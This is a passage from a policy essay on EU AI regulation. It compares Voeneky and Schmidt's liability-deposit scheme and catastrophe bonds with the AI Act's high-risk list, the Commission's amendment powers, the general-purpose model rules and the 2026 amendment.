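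Catastrophe bonds would bring in outside money. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* explains, investors buy the bond, a separate legal entity holds their money as security, and the developer pays them a regular premium. If a defined catastrophe happens, the money goes to the victims and the investors bear the loss. Regulators could require developers to have a minimum amount of this cover to get a licence.

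For product B, a bond of 2,000 would cost the company about 20 if investors charged only for the expected loss, though in practice they would want more. The premium would act as a deterrent, like the charge in Voeneky and Schmidt's formula, and the bond would cover the whole loss. But investors would have to estimate the same uncertain probability and might refuse to buy the bond. *AI Risk Bonds* (Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini, 2026) proposes a similar instrument for present-day AI, in which bonds for riskier systems would have to pay investors higher returns.

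*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) supports Voeneky and Schmidt's doubts about the insurance market. It concludes that traditional insurers cannot supply most of the cover needed for AI catastrophes, and recommends that the leading AI companies form a non-profit mutual to insure each other, with bonds providing additional money.

### The scheme still needs a legal list or definition

Voeneky and Schmidt also consider the objection that high-risk AI cannot be defined precisely, so regulation would cover too much. They answer that legislators would define the category after discussions with companies, developers and researchers, and should base it on the damage a product could do. They would limit it to the most evident cases to avoid overregulation.

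This answer protects companies better than it protects the public. The commission examines only products that the law treats as high-risk at first sight. It can decide that such a product is harmless, but Voeneky and Schmidt give it no power to examine products that the law leaves out. If legislators overlooked AI trading systems, for example, the commission could not assess them or require a deposit, even if new evidence of danger appeared.

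Legislators could instead write a general clause for any AI product that might cause major damage. This would cover unforeseen products, but a company could not easily tell whether the clause applied to it, and Voeneky and Schmidt criticise German traffic law for being too vague.

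## Is the Act too rigid? The high-risk list and general-purpose AI

Critics who call the AI Act rigid usually point out that Annex III names specific uses, so it omits dangerous uses that nobody foresaw, and that the 2021 draft had no rules for models that can do many different tasks. Defenders answer that the Commission can update the list and that legislators added rules for general-purpose models before they passed the Act.

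### How the Commission can change the list

Under Article 7, the Commission can add a use to Annex III, or change an existing entry, by delegated act. The use must belong to one of the eight areas already in the annex, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. To judge the risk, the Commission considers, for example, how widely people use the system, how independently it acts, whether it has already caused harm and whether those affected can avoid it. It also considers the system's benefits and the protection other EU laws give.

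The Commission can remove a use from the high-risk list if it no longer poses a significant risk and removing it does not lower the overall level of protection. Under the 2021 draft, the Commission could only add uses. The Commission can also change the four conditions in Article 6(3) under which a listed system is not classed as high-risk.

A delegated act takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, and either can extend this period by another three. This veto partly addresses Voeneky and Schmidt's worry about democratic legitimacy. The Commission holds the power to adopt these acts for five years from August 2024, and the power renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes renewal.

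The most important restriction is that the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list only within the eight existing areas. If schools began to use software that predicts which pupils will drop out, the Commission could add that use, because education is one of the areas. It could not add AI trading systems, the clearest gap that Voeneky and Schmidt identified, because no area covers financial markets. A market crash is also hard to describe as harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Only the Parliament and the Council can create a new area, through ordinary legislation.

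In *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), Cabral, a researcher at the University of Minho in Portugal, considers this a serious flaw. Cabral notes that even a narrow amendment to the EU's Cybersecurity Act took more than a year and a half. Any attempt to add an area could also reopen the debate about the whole AI Act. Legislators could instead amend Annex III through a separate law on a related subject or extend product safety law, but both routes are slow, and product law does not suit every system.

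The Commission must assess every year whether Annex III needs changes. By 2 August 2028, and every four years after that, it must also report on whether to extend the existing areas or add new ones. It can also propose an amendment at any other time.

The Commission is not known to have changed the high-risk list by December 2026, and it may not have had the power to. Article 7, which grants that power, is in the part of the Act that the 2026 amendment postponed. On a literal reading, the power starts only on 2 December 2027, 20 months before the first five-year period ends.

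### A list or a test?

Cabral would have preferred that each provider assess how much its system endangers people's rights, and that a system with a high enough risk count as high-risk in any field. The present list could remain as a presumption, so a CV sorter would be high-risk unless its provider showed that Article 6(3) exempted it.

He suggests building the test from the Act's fundamental rights impact assessment. The assessment would need some redesign, because the Act assigns it to deployers, who know where and on whom they will use the system, and providers often lack that information.

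The legal scholar Martin Ebers, in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also criticises the Act's closed categories, which can be too broad as well as too narrow. He supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act do not follow it, because legislators fixed the categories in advance instead of having risk assessed case by case. Ebers is more optimistic than Cabral, since he thinks the Act already contains enough tools to fix the problem.

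Defenders of the list value legal certainty. A company that finds its product in Annex III knows which duties to expect. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how to help companies classify their systems, contrasts these distinct categories with the qualitative thresholds in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

Cabral thinks companies could plan with more certainty under a stable test than under a list, because legislators might extend the list during the years it can take to develop a product. But that depends on how clear the test is. Two providers of the same product could reach different results, and neither could be sure that the authorities would agree.

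Providers would also have a financial reason to find their own systems harmless. Cabral replies that the presumption would preserve the current protection for listed uses, and that a provider close to the threshold might add safeguards to stay below it. His case is strongest for unlisted uses, because the Act does not currently require providers to assess whether these are high-risk. An assessment under Article 6(3) can only remove listed systems from the high-risk class.

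Despite his criticism, Cabral did not want to amend the Act immediately, because companies had only just begun to prepare for it. He proposed introducing the test when the EU next needed to add an area to the list. Legislators reopened the Act in 2026 but did not change the list.

### What companies and campaigners say

The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so it is too early to measure how well the list works. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) instead asked people preparing for the rules. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, commissioned the study, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported it.

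The researchers conducted 15 interviews in September and October 2025 and held a workshop with 15 participants. They chose companies of different sizes and sectors, along with civil society groups, and sorted the answers into recurring themes.

Interviewees broadly accepted the idea of stricter rules for riskier uses, but many companies could not tell which risk category their own systems belonged to. One industrial engineering company was still waiting for examples of where limited risk ends and high risk begins. Several interviewees doubted fixed categories altogether. The head of research at Empion, a recruitment technology company, argued that risk depends so much on context that it is hard to determine in advance. But an association of small digital companies praised the Act's clear definitions for providing legal certainty.

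Companies also wanted faster updates. A small legal technology firm complained that new models appear every two months, while legislators may meet only three times in half a year. SAP, the German software company, wanted to leave more to manufacturers' judgement because no law can predict every use. Civil society groups were more wary of flexibility. One saw the exemption for systems with little influence on a decision as a loophole, and others feared that politicians would use "simplification" to weaken the law.

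The study cannot show how common these views are, because the sample is small and the researchers do not report how many people held each one. Many of the companies would also save money under lighter rules. Still, their confusion is evidence against the claim that a list provides certainty by itself. Most proposals were for clearer guidance and gradual refinement. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), an earlier white paper from the project, concluded that companies struggled more with overlapping EU laws than with the AI Act itself.

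Hacker and colleagues propose moving employment, credit scoring and insurance from Annex III into laws for those sectors. They still see risks in AI at work, but think a dedicated directive would suit it better. This would make the rules more specific, but it would not address dangers that fall outside every regulated sector.

### How general-purpose AI entered the Act

The 2021 draft classified AI by its intended purpose. This works for a CV sorter but not for a large language model, because the same model can write a birthday card, rank job applicants or help a criminal write malicious code.

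Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, recalls that his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, and others raised the gap in a public consultation as early as August 2021. That November, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, suggested that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France took up the idea in 2022. The Council's position of December 2022 would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems that customers could use for high-risk purposes, and left the Commission to work out the details later.

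OpenAI had released ChatGPT a few days earlier, on 30 November. By January 2023 it had an estimated 100 million monthly users (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*). That spring, Hacker, Engel and Mauer (2023) observed in *Regulating ChatGPT and other Large Generative AI Models* that regulators in the EU and elsewhere had concentrated on conventional AI. Politicians disagreed on a remedy. In *Stellungnahme für den Bundestagsausschuss für Digitales*, a statement for a German parliamentary hearing, Muller (2023) described proposals ranging from a special status for general-purpose AI to its complete exclusion from the Act.

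In June 2023 the European Parliament backed separate rules for foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. Several governments, including those of France and Germany, challenged this approach. Negotiators reached a compromise in December after a 36-hour session.

Under the final Act, providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. For free and open-source models, only the copyright and training-data duties apply, unless the model carries systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

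The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). A computer performing a billion billion operations per second would take almost four months to do this many. The provider must notify the Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its abilities or number of users. It can change the threshold by delegated act as hardware and training methods improve.

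These powers are broader than those over Annex III, because the Commission can respond to a new danger from a powerful model whatever field people use it in. But the presumption is crude, because a developer with better methods may build an equally capable model with less computing, and a small model can still produce unfair results.

The details are also easier to update, because legislators left some of them to a voluntary code of practice, which they told the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to arrange. Nearly a thousand stakeholders helped to draft the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Uuk reports that more than 20 companies signed, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

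The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, order companies to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance. By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months, too short a time to judge whether it will use them firmly.

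### Voeneky's views on general-purpose models

Voeneky has said little in public about general-purpose AI. Her 2022 chapter with Schmidt came out a month before ChatGPT and discusses superhuman AI but not the language models that companies now build into their products.

In the University of Freiburg's November 2023 statement, Voeneky's colleagues made the remarks about chatbots. Müller mentioned chatbots' social prejudices, and Backofen suggested using AI to help regulate systems that change so quickly. Voeneky said more generally that people were starting to see that AI could bring "major disruptive risks". When she complained that the draft Act was not adaptive enough, negotiators were still arguing about general-purpose models, but she did not mention the rules for them.

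Her 2024 and 2025 chapters on AI regulation (listed in Vöneky, 2025, *Publikationen*) may assess the final rules, but their titles do not indicate that they do.

Two members of her research group were much more explicit in a 2024 article on the final Act, calling its regulation of general-purpose models a failure overall. They objected that smaller models can also endanger fundamental rights, and that legislators used "systemic risk" inconsistently. They would have preferred the Act to require providers of all general-purpose models to assess certain risks. Voeneky has not publicly adopted these conclusions.

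### Did the law adapt, or did the legislators?

Uuk rejects the common claim that ChatGPT proved the AI Act obsolete. He argues that the EU noticed a technological change during the negotiations, revised the text and set up institutions that can keep the rules up to date. The AI Office has more than 125 staff, and a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts can alert it to systemic risks. Uuk helped shape the rules he defends, but concedes that only enforcement will show whether they are enough.

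The history supports his view that the legislators were willing to learn, but it does not show that the 2021 draft was flexible, because they could add a chapter only while the law was still under negotiation. If ChatGPT had appeared a year after the Act entered into force, the Commission could not have created that chapter by delegated act. Cabral cites the same episode as an example of the "regulatory panic" that a closed list can cause.

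Uuk's argument is stronger for the final Act, because it includes the code, the adjustable threshold and the power to designate individual models. The Scientific Panel resembles Voeneky and Schmidt's expert commission, since its members must have no ties to AI providers. But the panel only advises the AI Office, while their commission would decide how much money a company must deposit.

Both sides can find support in the 2026 amendment. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025, and the Parliament and the Council adopted it the following July. Eight months is quick for EU legislation, and less than half the time Cabral's example took. During negotiations, legislators added a ban that the Commission had not proposed, the Act's ninth, on AI that generates abusive sexual images. They also put the AI Office in charge of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model,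 so that one authority can examine both the system and the model.

The EU needed new legislation for all of this, even to move a deadline. The original Act set fixed dates for the high-risk rules and had no procedure for delaying them if the technical standards were late. The Commission proposed that the rules start some months after it confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, or by a final date at the latest. The Parliament and the Council chose new fixed dates instead, which gave companies certainty but left out the kind of built-in adjustment that Voeneky wants.

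Most of the other changes reduced or delayed companies' duties. An adaptive law would sometimes do that, but Voeneky also wants rules that contain risks quickly. The amendment added no new high-risk uses and postponed the rules for the existing ones. The new ban is the main evidence that legislators can also tighten the Act quickly, at least when the harm is obvious and few people defend the practice.

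### A deposit for a model with no fixed use

Voeneky and Schmidt designed their deposit scheme for products such as autonomous vehicles, where experts can describe the possible accidents. With a general-purpose model, the expert commission would first have to decide who pays the deposit. It could require one from each company that builds a product on the model, but a small company may know little about how the developer trained it. The alternative is to require the deposit from the developer, who does not know what all its customers will do with the model.

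Interviewees in the study by Hacker and colleagues described the same difficulty under the AI Act. Jungheinrich, a German maker of forklifts and warehouse systems, called it a "chicken-and-egg problem" because a provider cannot give its customer all the necessary information without knowing how the customer will use the system. BMW pointed out that a customer who has extensively modified a model may have duties that only the original developer can fulfil.

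The amount would be even harder to set. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 products use the same model, each has a 1% chance of failing, and each failure costs €20 million. The developer is liable for the damage and has €500 million. If the failures are independent, about one product will fail, and the developer can easily pay. More than 25 would have to fail to bankrupt it, which is so unlikely that Voeneky and Schmidt's formula gives a deposit of practically zero.

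Now suppose a single flaw in the model makes all 100 products fail together, again with a probability of 1%. The damage would be €2 billion, and the developer could not pay €1.5 billion of it. The formula then gives a deposit of €15 million. The average damage is €20 million in both cases, so the commission would have to know how failures are connected as well as how often they happen.

Regular reassessment would help, because the commission could raise the deposit once it saw which products relied on the model and what went wrong. The scheme could also use the Act's 10²⁵ threshold to decide which models the commission examines first. It would have to treat the free release of a model as market entry, or developers who give their models away would owe no deposit.

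A deposit would set money aside before damage occurs, which the Act does not do. But the commission would still need the tests, incident reports and technical documentation that the Act requires from developers.
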